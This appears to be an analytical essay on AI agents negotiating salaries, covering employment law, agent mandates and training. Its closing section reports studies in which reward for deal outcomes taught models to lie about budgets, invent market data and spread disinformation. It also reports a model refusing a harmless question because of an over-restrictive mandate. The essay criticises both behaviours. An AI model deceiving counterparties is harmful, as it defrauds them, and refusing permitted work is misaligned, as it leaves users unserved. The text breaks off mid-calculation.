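California's civil rights regulations apply to systems that make or "facilitate" employment decisions. They define an employer's agent broadly enough to include a company that makes pay decisions for the employer through software, which would cover the provider of a negotiating agent. Epstein Becker Green explains that officials can also consider whether anyone tested the system for bias. Illinois hasn't settled what its notices must contain, because its civil rights agency proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them in June. Texas's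 AI law forbids only intentional discrimination.

Colorado's law offers the most to rejected applicants. Legislators passed it in May 2026 to replace a broader 2024 act that never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), employers have to tell people when they are interacting with a covered system. If the system makes a decision against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The applicant can correct false personal data and ask for meaningful human review. If the software misread a résumé as showing no recent work, for example, the applicant would have a way to get the error fixed.

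The act covers decisions about compensation as well as hiring, so it should apply to an AI agent that negotiates salaries. The act is less clear about when a salary counts as an adverse outcome. If the agent settles at $113,000 and the employer would have paid $135,000, the candidate has done badly but doesn't know it, so has no reason to ask for a review. Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on the explanations, and could use them to clarify when a salary counts as adverse.

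Applicants can't sue under the Colorado act itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. But Argento, Gordon and Wang note in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that the act divides liability for discrimination between developers and employers according to fault, and voids some contract clauses that would shift the cost between them. The rules may change again, because Elon Musk's company xAI can renew its constitutional challenge once they are final.

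An employer that hires across the country would do best to give every applicant an early notice, a true explanation and access to a person, which is simpler than having the agent work out which state each applicant lives in. Employers also have little reason to wait for Congress to override the states. The most comprehensive federal bill, a discussion draft from June 2026, would limit state laws on developing AI models but leave states free to regulate how employers use them.

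### The EU's delayed rules on hiring

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates as *high-risk*. This category also includes AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of a job, so an AI agent that negotiates salaries for an employer is probably high-risk too. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the system works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers have to keep logs, tell applicants that they are using the system, and assign a competent person to oversee it.

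These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. High-risk rules for hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Not all AI used in employment is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A tool that only schedules interviews could well fall outside the category.

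Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. An AI interviewer therefore can't listen for nervousness in a candidate's voice and lower its offer. The ban doesn't cover inferring nervousness from the wording of an email, because text isn't biometric data. An employer's agent still shouldn't do this, because it would make pay depend on how anxious a candidate sounds.

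### Posted ranges and the private ceiling

California, Colorado, New York and several other states require most employers to include a pay range in job adverts. In New York, the employer must believe in good faith that the range is accurate when it posts the job. California requires a good-faith estimate of what the employer reasonably expects to pay a new hire.

None of these laws requires an employer to reveal its walk-away point, but that figure can be evidence of whether the posted range was honest. In the running example, the employer posted $105,000 to $140,000 and authorised its agent to pay up to $135,000. The range can still be accurate if the employer chose the lower ceiling because this candidate has less experience than it hoped for. But if it never intended to pay anyone more than $135,000, the top $5,000 of the range was never available. A system like Orbis's stores the ceiling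 as a setting, perhaps with the date someone entered it, which would make bad faith much easier to prove than if only a manager knew the ceiling.

A posted pay range also makes some bluffs riskier. If the advert gives a maximum of $140,000 and the agent says the job can pay no more than $118,000, either the advert or the agent has misled the candidate. The agent could truthfully say that the employer is offering *this candidate* $118,000, and explain why.

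The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 7, 2026, gives applicants a right to know the starting pay or its range early enough for an informed negotiation. The employer can put it in the advert or provide it before the interview. An AI interviewer that asks what the candidate wants to earn before anyone has disclosed the range would deny the candidate the information the directive is meant to provide. Directives work through national law, so an agent has to check the rules in the country where the job is.

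### Asking about past pay, or guessing it

Many of the same places restrict questions about past pay. The EU directive bans employers from asking about it. California forbids an employer to seek an applicant's salary history "personally or through an agent", so the ban still applies if the employer has software ask. New York City's law also forbids employers to search public records for past pay or rely on it when negotiating. Under that law, an employer's agent can't look up the salary of a candidate who works for a state university, even if the university publishes it.

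An employer's agent may be able to estimate a candidate's current salary without asking or searching for it. From the candidate's job title, employer and home address, it could infer that they earn about $88,000 and open at $108,000 instead of $122,500. Legislators wrote salary-history bans to cover questions, searches and known figures, and it is unsettled whether the bans also cover inferences. The employer could argue that an estimate isn't salary history. The candidate could reply that the agent still sought the same fact and relied on it in the same way.

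The candidate's argument is better, because the laws exist to stop low pay from following people from job to job, and an accurate guess has the same effect as an answer. The inference could also lead to a discrimination claim if it lowers offers to women or ethnic minorities. Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer's agent should estimate what the job pays in the market, never what the candidate earns now. A provider can test this by changing the candidate's last employer to one known for higher pay, keeping the duties and experience the same, and checking that the opening offer doesn't change.

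Employers in California and New York City may still ask what a candidate hopes to earn. A rival offer is probably not salary history, since the candidate has never been paid that amount. The salary history laws there therefore don't protect the $112,000.

A candidate's agent can forfeit the protection that these laws do give. In both places, an employer may use past pay if the applicant volunteers it without prompting. An agent that copies its client's past pay of $88,000 from the client's files into a cover letter has arguably volunteered it. It is unclear whether a disclosure counts as voluntary if the client never approved it, so the agent should leave past pay out unless the client asks to include it.

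### When a job seeker's agent is an employment agency

Governments have regulated employment agencies for more than a century, mainly because some of them charged desperate people for jobs that didn't exist. The International Labour Organization's Convention 181, from 1997, prohibits private agencies from charging workers any fees, directly or indirectly. Governments can make exceptions for certain workers and services if this is in the workers' interests. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, and the United States and the United Kingdom haven't.

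The UK has a similar ban. Under the Employment Agencies Act 1973, an agency may not charge people for finding them work or trying to, with exceptions for entertainers, models and a few others. The definition of an agency includes services that find people work by providing information, so it is broad enough to cover quite a lot of software. An agent that finds vacancies and applies to them for £30 a month could easily count as an agency charging an unlawful fee. A company may charge for rewriting a CV, but an agency can't refuse to search for jobs unless the person buys that service. The American reverse recruiter described earlier, which charges a monthly fee and 10% of salary, would have serious trouble operating under the Act.

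American states mostly regulate such fees instead of banning them. New York requires agencies that charge job seekers to get a licence, and caps what they can charge. California requires them to post a bond. These rules predate software that can apply for jobs in bulk, so a provider can't assume that they don't cover a monthly subscription. A chatbot that only gives interview advice is unlikely to count as an agency, but an agent that contacts employers, submits applications and bargains over the offer is more likely to.

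Bans on charging workers push providers towards charging employers, as Jack & Jill does, which creates the conflict of interest described earlier. The bans protect job seekers from exploitation by agencies but make it harder for them to buy an advocate who works only for them. Governments could permit a small flat fee for an agent that takes no money from employers, using the kind of exception that Convention 181 allows. They should keep the ban on upfront fees for access to particular jobs, which is where most of the old abuses occurred.

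Employment agencies also have duties under discrimination law. Title VII covers anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, even without charging. Judge Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it finds candidates for employers. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, Indeed's Talent Scout and Jill do look for candidates, so that reasoning might not protect them.

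The second half of the definition could also apply to a candidate's own agent. If the agent shows women lower-paid vacancies than it shows equally qualified men, its provider may be illegally discriminating against the agent's own clients. A Title VII claim would be more practical than one for breach of loyalty, because the statute already exists and the client wouldn't need to prove that the provider was a fiduciary.

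### Scores and hidden files on applicants

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission before it obtains such a report. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that the employer must also give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes.

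Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that these rules cover AI scores. In January 2026 they sued the hiring-software company Eightfold (*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*), accusing it of secretly collecting sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scoring them from 0 to 5. According to Epstein Becker Green, they allege that the data included social media profiles, location and device activity. They need to show only that Eightfold produced what the Act calls "consumer reports" without following the Act's procedures, not that the scores were biased.

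Eightfold denies the allegations. It says it uses data that candidates deliberately share or its customers provide, and that the Act doesn't apply to software for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the argument). A judge heard its motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and hadn't ruled by September.

The source of an agent's data should matter a great deal. An agent that scores only the application works much like an employee reading résumés. If it adds information from other websites and supplies the result to many employers, it works more like a background-check company, and applicants have the same need to see and correct the file. An employer can avoid most of the risk by limiting its agent to information from the application, interviews and tests.

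If Kistler and Bhaumik win, systems like the one they describe will have difficulty rejecting applicants instantly. The employer's agent would have to send the applicant the report and wait for a response before rejecting them. That would slow hiring slightly, but a few days' delay is worthwhile to catch a file that describes the wrong person.

A candidate's agent may also pass on a file. Jack, for example, gives hiring managers information about the people it introduces, in return for a fee from the employer. The Act's exception for some communications by recruiters who have the candidate's consent may cover this. It is safest for the agent to let the candidate review and correct the information before sending it.

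### Whether an agent's "yes" is binding

If a candidate's agent writes "We accept $120,000" without asking the candidate, in almost every US state the candidate can't escape the deal just by saying that only software agreed to it. These states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

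The Act doesn't fully settle whether the agent's message counts as the candidate's. With a human agent, a court would ask about *apparent authority*, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A candidate probably creates it by telling the employer "my agent handles everything about the offer," but an agent can't create it just by announcing its own authority.

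Because software isn't legally a person, a court might skip this test and treat the message as the candidate's own act, like a letter they had arranged to send automatically. That would be harsher, since it could bind a candidate to an acceptance they had expressly forbidden, or an employer to a salary above its ceiling. Applying the rule for human agents by analogy seems better, because it protects an employer that relied on what the candidate did but not one that relied only on the software's statements.

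Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some mistakes. A candidate who types $105,000 to an AI interviewer but meant $150,000 can undo the result if the interviewer gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly, and they haven't benefited from the deal. This protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with the other side's software, but it doesn't cover a mistake by the candidate's own agent.

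For that, the candidate would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which allows relief more readily when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. In the staged interview described earlier, Victor proposed $60,000 after Pat had given a range starting at $85,000. An employer could hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect an error. But if an agent accepts $117,000 when its client's minimum is $118,000, the employer would see nothing wrong, and the candidate may be held to that salary.

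Being bound by an agreement matters less in most American jobs, because either side can usually end the employment at any time. A candidate can resign, and an employer can withdraw an offer or dismiss the new hire, though it may owe compensation if the person left another job relying on its promise. Some terms can outlast the job, such as a duty to repay a signing bonus, a ban on working for competitors or an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. An agent should never accept such terms without showing them to its client.

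Both agents can avoid most of the problem by stating early that nothing is final until the candidate and an authorised manager have signed the same document, but they then have to act accordingly. If an employer's agent tells a candidate to resign from their job before anyone has signed, the standard disclaimer at the bottom of its emails may not protect the employer.

### Jobs covered by a union

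When most employees in a group choose a union, US law makes it the *exclusive representative* of the whole group (the bargaining unit). The employer has to bargain with the union over pay, hours and working conditions. It can't make separate deals with employees without the union, whether through a manager or an AI agent. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the Supreme Court held that individual contracts can't override what the union negotiated. The Court was wary even of individual deals that favour the employee, because an employer could use them to weaken support for the union.

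An applicant isn't in the bargaining unit yet, so the employer can generally choose whom to hire without the union's agreement. But the union contract applies once the person starts. If that contract set the salary for the job in the running example at $118,000, the employer's agent couldn't agree to $113,000, and it could agree to $125,000 only if the contract allowed it. The haggling described earlier would then be pointless, and both agents would serve their principals better by checking that the employer had put the candidate on the right step of the pay scale.

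Some union contracts set only minimum pay and let individuals bargain for more, as is common in film and television. An agent can then negotiate above the minimum and discuss matters the contract leaves open, perhaps including the start date. The employer should give its agent the relevant parts of the contract as fixed limits, since a language model trained on ordinary salary negotiations may otherwise offer a trade that the employer has no right to make.

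After workers choose a union, the employer generally has to keep existing terms in place while the two sides bargain over a first contract. If the employer has always paid new hires from a fixed scale and now brings in an agent that sets each salary individually, the union could reasonably object that the employer has to negotiate this change. Such an employer should talk to the union before turning the agent on.

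The federal statute doesn't cover managers or supervisors, and public employees have separate laws. Some countries give workers a say in how employers select staff. In Germany, for example, an employer needs its works council's consent to selection guidelines, even if the employer uses AI to draw them up.

An AI agent representing an employee in a bargaining unit can't replace the union. It can explain what the union contract entitles the employee to, but it can't negotiate a private raise that the contract doesn't allow. Federal labor law generally lets employees discuss their pay with each other, even if they aren't in a union, so an employer's agent shouldn't ask a new hire to keep the salary secret.

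### Whether an employer has to deal with a candidate's agent

Candidates can generally use an agent to prepare, but no general rule requires a private employer to talk to it. An employer may insist on hearing from the candidate directly, even if the employer itself uses an AI interviewer. The AI AGENT Act would change this on large platforms, but it is still a bill.

Disability law may create an exception. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants unless this would cause undue hardship. For someone with a severe stammer, an agent that speaks for them in a salary call might be a reasonable accommodation, particularly if the job involves little talking. The employer would have a stronger case for refusing if the call tested a skill the job requires. An employer that automatically blocks all candidates' agents could reject such a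 request without anyone considering it, so it should give applicants an easy way to reach a person.

California law also lets people authorise someone else, including a company, to make certain privacy requests for them. From January 2027, a candidate's provider might use this to opt its client out of automated decisions or ask what data an employer holds. Before opting a client out, the provider should warn them that doing so could slow the review, and let them decide.

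## Writing down what the agent may do

Employment law leaves most of a negotiation to the two sides, so an agent depends on its principal for instructions. Many principals will type something like "get me the best deal", and two candidates could mean different things by it. Suppose the employer in the running example offers $123,500 for office work or $119,500 for remote work. The remote job is better for a candidate who values working from home at $6,000 a year, and worse for one who values it at $3,000.

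The instruction also leaves out whether the agent may mention the $112,000 offer, how much risk of losing the job the candidate will accept, and which methods are off limits. A smarter model can't work out the answers by reasoning harder, because they depend on the candidate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make under a short goal such as "be helpful and safe", and that ambiguity causes more problems as models act more independently.

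People also forget terms other than money. In the web-domain experiment described earlier, Yang and Nyarko found that only 20 of 158 pairs had filled in any terms besides the price when they first agreed. An agent should therefore go through a list of possible terms with its client and put the answers in a *mandate*, the written record of what it may do, say, reveal and accept.

### The best deal within limits

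A better instruction than "get me the best deal" has two parts:

> The agent should consider only actions that are truthful, authorised, lawful and respectful of confidences. Among these, it should choose the one with the highest expected surplus for the principal.

The agent first rules out every action that fails any of the four tests, then compares the gains from the remaining actions. Mathematicians call this constrained optimisation.

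Suppose the employer has offered $120,000. As calculated earlier, asking for $125,000 with a 5% risk of losing the deal gives the candidate an expected surplus of $12,350. Inventing a rival offer of $130,000 might have a 90% chance of getting that salary and a 10% chance of ending the talks, for an expected surplus of $16,200. The agent should still ask for $125,000, because the lie fails the first test and is ruled out before the agent compares expected surpluses.

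Subtracting a penalty for lying wouldn't reliably keep the agent honest. With a penalty of $3,000, the lie still has the highest score, at $13,200. A penalty of $5,000 is enough here, but not if all the other amounts double, as they might for a senior job. The agent would then be most likely to lie when the most money was at stake, which is also when the lie would cost the employer most. Whatever the penalty, the sum is unfair because the candidate's gain doesn't compensate the employer. Penalties would also fail to enforce limits on the agent's authority, such as a minimum salary, because the agent could ignore a limit whenever the benefit was large enough.

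Fixed limits will sometimes forbid an action that would do more good than harm. But they rarely leave the agent without a permitted option, because it can usually decline to answer or consult its client. One exception is the lapsed rival offer described earlier, if the candidate wants the lapse kept secret. The agent must then either mislead the employer by staying silent or break the candidate's confidence by correcting the statement. To prevent this, any permission in the mandate to state a fact should include permission to correct it.

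### Existing templates

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires a model that acts independently to stay within a clear *scope of autonomy* that the user also understands, and no developer or user can override this rule. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests recording it in fixed fields, such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, so that software can check and enforce it. Every scope must also have an end time, when the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The same limits apply to any agent to which the model delegates work.

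OpenAI's example is a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to book it. Written instructions for a salary negotiation need more fields, because the agent can do harm by what it says as well as by what it spends.

Greenwood's tests of loyalty used two sample documents from the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative that a provider could adapt. *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2* lists the provider's duties, and *Agent Authorization & Preferences File v0.1* (2025) records what one user allows. Under the contract, the provider is liable if the agent exceeds its authority, and the user is responsible for what the agent does within it. They share liability if the agent goes wrong because an instruction was ambiguous, so a candidate who gives vague instructions may have to pay for part of the mistake.

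The authorisation file is for shopping and has no fields for bargaining. It requires separate authorisation for purchases over $200, excludes subscriptions that renew automatically, and denies the agent access to the user's purchase history. The user can revoke any permission, and the provider then has 60 seconds to end the access.

Two rules in the file also conflict. One lets the agent buy items under $50 from approved sellers without asking, while the other requires confirmation for every purchase. A provider should check each mandate for such conflicts and have the agent follow the stricter rule until the client resolves them.

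A list of restrictions can lead an agent to refuse things it is allowed to do. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini these duties and limits and asked it what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth. It refused to answer on the grounds that it could only carry out transactions with certain vendors, although nothing in the file restricted answering questions. A mandate should therefore list both what the agent may do without asking and what it may not do.

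### The candidate's mandate

The candidate in the running example might give these instructions.

| Field | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Goals and trade-offs | Get the most valuable package, counting remote work as $6,000 a year. I prefer a March start but won't give up pay for it. |
| Walk-away point | Refuse $112,000 or less in the office, and $106,000 or less for remote work. |
| Risk | Press only if it raises my expected surplus. Never take more than a 20% risk of losing an offer, or 5% once the offer is worth $120,000 to me. |
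| Facts to assert | I have five years' experience as a data analyst (references). Similar local jobs pay a median of $124,000 (November salary survey). I would value remote work. |
| Facts to withhold | My other offer, my walk-away points, the $6,000 figure, my current pay, my savings and my health. |
| Allowed without asking | Research pay, answer questions from my confirmed CV, make and decline proposals within these limits, and correct your own statements. |
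| Needs my approval | Accepting an offer, ending the talks, sending documents, or agreeing to repay a bonus, avoid competitors or use arbitration. |
| Stop and ask me | If a message looks like a mistake, a fact listed here stops being true, a new term comes up, or you can't verify who you are dealing with. |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on December 17, the day before my other offer expires. |

The risk limits are stricter than the break-even formula given earlier, which allowed a risk of up to 50% when the employer had offered $116,000. This candidate has little saved and will accept a risk of at most 20%. The agent's estimates of risk will be rough, so it should give its reasons along with each estimate.

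Each fact has a source beside it, which lets the agent answer an employer who asks how it knows.

The expiry time should also apply to the agent's proposals. If the agent asks for $125,000 at 5 p.m. and the employer agrees at 7 p.m., the two sides may disagree about whether they have a deal. The agent can avoid this by putting a deadline of 6 p.m. or earlier on every proposal.

Candidates will change their minds as they learn more. Yang and Nyarko describe negotiation software from 1997 that suggested better deals based on preferences people had entered beforehand. Users found the suggestions unattractive because their preferences had changed during the talks. An agent should ask its client to review the mandate after the first serious offer, but it shouldn't revise the mandate itself.

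### The employer's mandate

The employer's version can be shorter, because its agent has fewer personal facts to protect.

| Field | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Goals and trade-offs | Fill the post by March 15. Remote work costs us $2,000 a year. |
| Walk-away point | Pay no more than $135,000 in the office or $133,000 for remote work. |
| Facts to assert | The posted range, the duties and last year's bonuses (payroll records). |
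| Facts to withhold | Our ceilings, other applicants' details and individual employees' pay. |
| Needs the manager's approval | Any salary above $125,000, any promise about future pay, and the final contract. |
| Stop and ask | If the candidate requests a disability accommodation or names a salary below the posted range. |
| Expiry | December 23, or when someone accepts the job. |

An employer also needs to name the manager whose instructions the agent follows. A recruiter might want the post filled this week while the finance department wants to save $5,000, and the agent shouldn't have to choose between them.

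### The candidate orders a lie

Suppose the employer offers $120,000 and the candidate tells the agent to falsely claim a rival offer of $130,000. The agent should refuse, since the lie would probably be fraud, and tell the candidate straight away that it has refused. If it silently ignored the instruction, the candidate would think the employer had heard the claim and wasn't impressed.

The agent shouldn't report the client to the employer. It hasn't told the employer anything false, and the client's request is confidential. OpenAI's 2025 rules also forbid a model from appointing itself an enforcer of law or morality. The agent can suggest that the client ask for $130,000 based on the pay survey, since that doesn't require a rival offer.

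A candidate might try to get around the refusal by entering "rival offer: $130,000" in the mandate as a fact. An agent can usually take its client's word about their own life, as a human agent would, unless it has reason to doubt it. If this client reported an offer of $112,000 last week and changed the figure just after the agent refused to lie, the agent should ask to see the offer letter before mentioning the higher figure.

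### The employer makes an obvious mistake

After talks at around $121,000, the employer's agent sends a written offer of $211,000. Someone has almost certainly swapped two digits, since the posted range ends at $140,000. The candidate's agent should ask the employer to confirm the salary and tell its client what it has asked. Asking reveals nothing confidential and won't endanger a genuine offer.

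Accepting quickly would probably gain the candidate nothing, because a court could undo the deal under the law of mistake described earlier. By then, the candidate might have turned down the $112,000 job. If the candidate sees the letter first and orders the agent to accept without comment, the agent should still refuse, because accepting would mean writing as though it believed the figure.

The agent doesn't have to correct the employer's poor judgement. If the employer offers $128,000 because it overestimates how many companies want this candidate, that is still the salary it meant to offer. The agent can recommend accepting it, unless the agent caused the overestimate by saying something false.

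### An offer expires while the candidate is on a plane

At 4 p.m., the employer offers $126,000 with remote work and gives the agent until 6 p.m. to reply. The candidate's flight lands at 9 p.m. The offer is worth $20,000 a year more to the candidate than their other job offer, and the agent is confident that they would take it. The agent still can't accept, because the candidate reserved that decision. OpenAI's 2025 rules don't allow an action outside the agreed scope, even if it seems to be in the user's best interest.

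The agent should try to reach the candidate, then tell the employer that only the candidate can accept and ask it to hold the offer until morning. An employer that has spent weeks choosing someone has a good reason to wait one more night. If it refuses, the candidate may lose an excellent job, which is a real drawback of the rule. But an agent that accepts whenever it is confident will sometimes be wrong, and this candidate might have decided on the way to the airport to stay in their present job.

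The candidate can avoid the problem by adding a line to the mandate in advance: "If an offer will expire before you can reach me, accept any remote job at $124,000 or more that contains none of the terms I need to approve." The agent would then have the authority to accept the $126,000 offer, and the choice would still be the candidate's. The agent should ask about expiring offers when it helps to write the mandate, especially if the candidate is about to travel. It should also keep the $124,000 minimum secret, since an employer that knew the figure could offer exactly that during the flight.

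### Adviser or delegate

A candidate who dislikes these risks can use the agent only as an adviser and send every message personally. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advising with delegating in an experiment where 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different, private amount to each player. Everyone played three games with the same model, which had a different role in each. As an adviser it suggested moves, as a coach it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate it moved for the player, who couldn't veto the move. Players could also take any turn without the AI.

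When asked which AI they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. But Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier experiment as evidence that people did better with the delegate. Groups with access to the delegate gained about 16% more value than groups without AI, while groups with the adviser gained only about 1% more.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a gain this large would turn up about 3% of the time even if the delegate made no difference, or 10% after correcting for the fact that three kinds of help were tested. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers earned slightly more than those who used the delegate, perhaps because better players preferred to play for themselves.

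Zhu, Thain and colleagues think that people wasted good advice by ignoring it or making it more cautious. But when someone accepted an offer that a player had made using the adviser, the trade created almost as much value as one the delegate proposed. Players also had only 60 seconds for each turn, including about ten seconds waiting for the model to respond, whereas a candidate usually has at least a day to think about advice.

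Hiring also differs from the game because nobody gives a candidate exact values for each term. A candidate may not realise until a remote offer arrives that they would miss having colleagues around. It therefore makes sense to let the agent handle the routine exchange of proposals but only advise on decisions that are personal or hard to undo.

The researchers suggest a compromise called "draft-and-hold", in which the agent shows the user a planned action and carries it out unless the user vetoes it in time. This would work well for a counteroffer within the mandate. But the agent should accept a job only if the user explicitly approves, or a candidate could take a job by missing a notification. Asking for approval too often doesn't work, because OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps get used to approving everything.

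### Which limits the principal may lift

AI developers and researchers disagree about which of a client's instructions an agent should follow. The Stanford contract requires the agent to follow every lawful instruction. Stating a false walk-away point is usually lawful, so the agent would have to do it if told to. OpenAI makes honesty a default that an explicit instruction can override, which leads to the same result.

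Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, is stricter. Anthropic wants Claude to help the people it works for without acting deceptively, and Lawfare explains that the constitution's values take priority over instructions from a user or from Anthropic itself. A candidate's order to bluff therefore shouldn't change what Claude tells the employer.

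OpenAI's best argument is that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a vast number of people. It also argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from honesty transparent. In a negotiation, though, the departure is transparent only to the client who asked for it, because the employer hears the false minimum but never sees the instruction.

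Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's reason for strictness, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as these systems grow more capable and influential. In hiring, thousands of clients rely on the reputation of a provider's agents, so one client shouldn't be able to damage it. If one candidate's agent bluffs and the employer finds out, the employer will doubt the next candidate's agent when it truthfully reports an offer of $130,000.

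A sensible way to settle the disagreement is to ask whom each limit protects and let clients give up only their own protection.

| Limit | Mainly protects | Can the candidate lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $112,000 offer private | The candidate | Yes, after a warning |
| Ask before accepting | The candidate | Yes, for offers that meet terms set in advance |
| Keep a former colleague's salary private | The colleague | No, but the colleague can |
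| Make no false claims | The employer and other clients | No |
| Obey the law | The public and both sides | No |

This leaves the client with less control than a strict duty of obedience would. But the refusals are narrow enough to list in advance, so the agent doesn't have to make a new moral judgement about each order.

The provider's power over the mandate also needs a limit. OpenAI's order of authority places the company that builds an application above the person using it, so a provider could tell the agent to settle quickly even if the candidate had told it to hold out. The contract should require the provider to follow the client's mandate and disclose any of its instructions that affect how the agent bargains.

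## Training an agent to advocate honestly

A mandate works only if the model follows it even when a lie would win a better deal, and that depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Developers usually reward a negotiating model for getting good deals, which can teach it to deceive without further safeguards.

### How a model learns to negotiate

The cheapest method is to put instructions in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects example negotiations and adjusts the model to produce similar messages, so the model also learns any habits in those examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model negotiates many times, usually against another model, and a program scores each result. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

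Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They had DeepSeek-R1 haggle with itself over prices and trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate the transcripts. Those models then practised against GPT-4.1, attempting each negotiation eight times, and training made them more likely to repeat what they did in the attempts that scored above average.

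Suppose a candidate's agent trains this way in the running example, where the candidate's other offer is $112,000. In six of eight attempts, the agent bargains honestly and settles at $120,000, for a surplus of $8,000. In the other two, it invents a rival offer and settles at $128,000, for a surplus of $16,000. The average surplus is $10,000, so the dishonest attempts score $6,000 above average and the honest ones $2,000 below. Training therefore makes the lie more likely, although nobody asked for it and the score depended only on the salary.

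*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses a reward of this kind. Whether or not it is honest, a seller earns the value of its own deal, with a fixed penalty for failing to agree and small penalties for malformed messages and slow bargaining.

### Better deals, less honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how such a reward affects honesty. They trained Qwen3-8B to trade groceries and rewarded it only for its share of the gain. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful the model was about its walk-away point, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest).

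Training lowered the model's honesty by 0.35 points when it played the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it played the seller. One version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's walk-away point, so buyers lost money on average. The models were also less honest in tests with more expensive goods.

The trained buyer seems to have gained its advantage mainly through its messages. When the researchers allowed only price offers, that advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed very few deals, which suggests that it relied on extreme offers.

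A developer can easily mistake this kind of deception for skill. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a larger Qwen model to buy retail products. In one negotiation, the model had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and later offered $30, adding "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The model's statement was false, since it could have offered $26 more, but the paper presents it as persuasion. The training reward penalised offers above the budget but not false statements about it.

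Training on example negotiations can also teach an agent to make things up. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on example negotiations over second-hand goods. The share of its messages that mentioned market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task supplied no market data, so the model made up some of these comparisons. Before training a hiring agent on successful negotiations, a developer should remove any in which someone succeeded by lying.

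### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models compete for an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, voters or readers, who chose between pairs of messages.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained each model on the messages that won. *Text feedback* also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harms. The sales results were as follows:

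| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The paper's headline result combines a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The other method's 14.0% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in the test set of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

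The social media results are harder to dismiss. Text feedback raised Qwen's win rate by 7.5 points, but it also raised the share of its posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou count an increase in harmful content in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell.

These problems appeared even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, a model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. El and Zou didn't test job applications, but rewarding a résumé-writing agent for winning interviews would create the same risk.

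### How large a penalty must be

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the score when the agent lies. Suppose a lie gains $8,000, a checker catches 30% of lies, and the penalty for each one it catches is $20,000. The expected penalty is 30% × $20,000, or $6,000, so lying still gains $2,000 on average. For honesty to pay:

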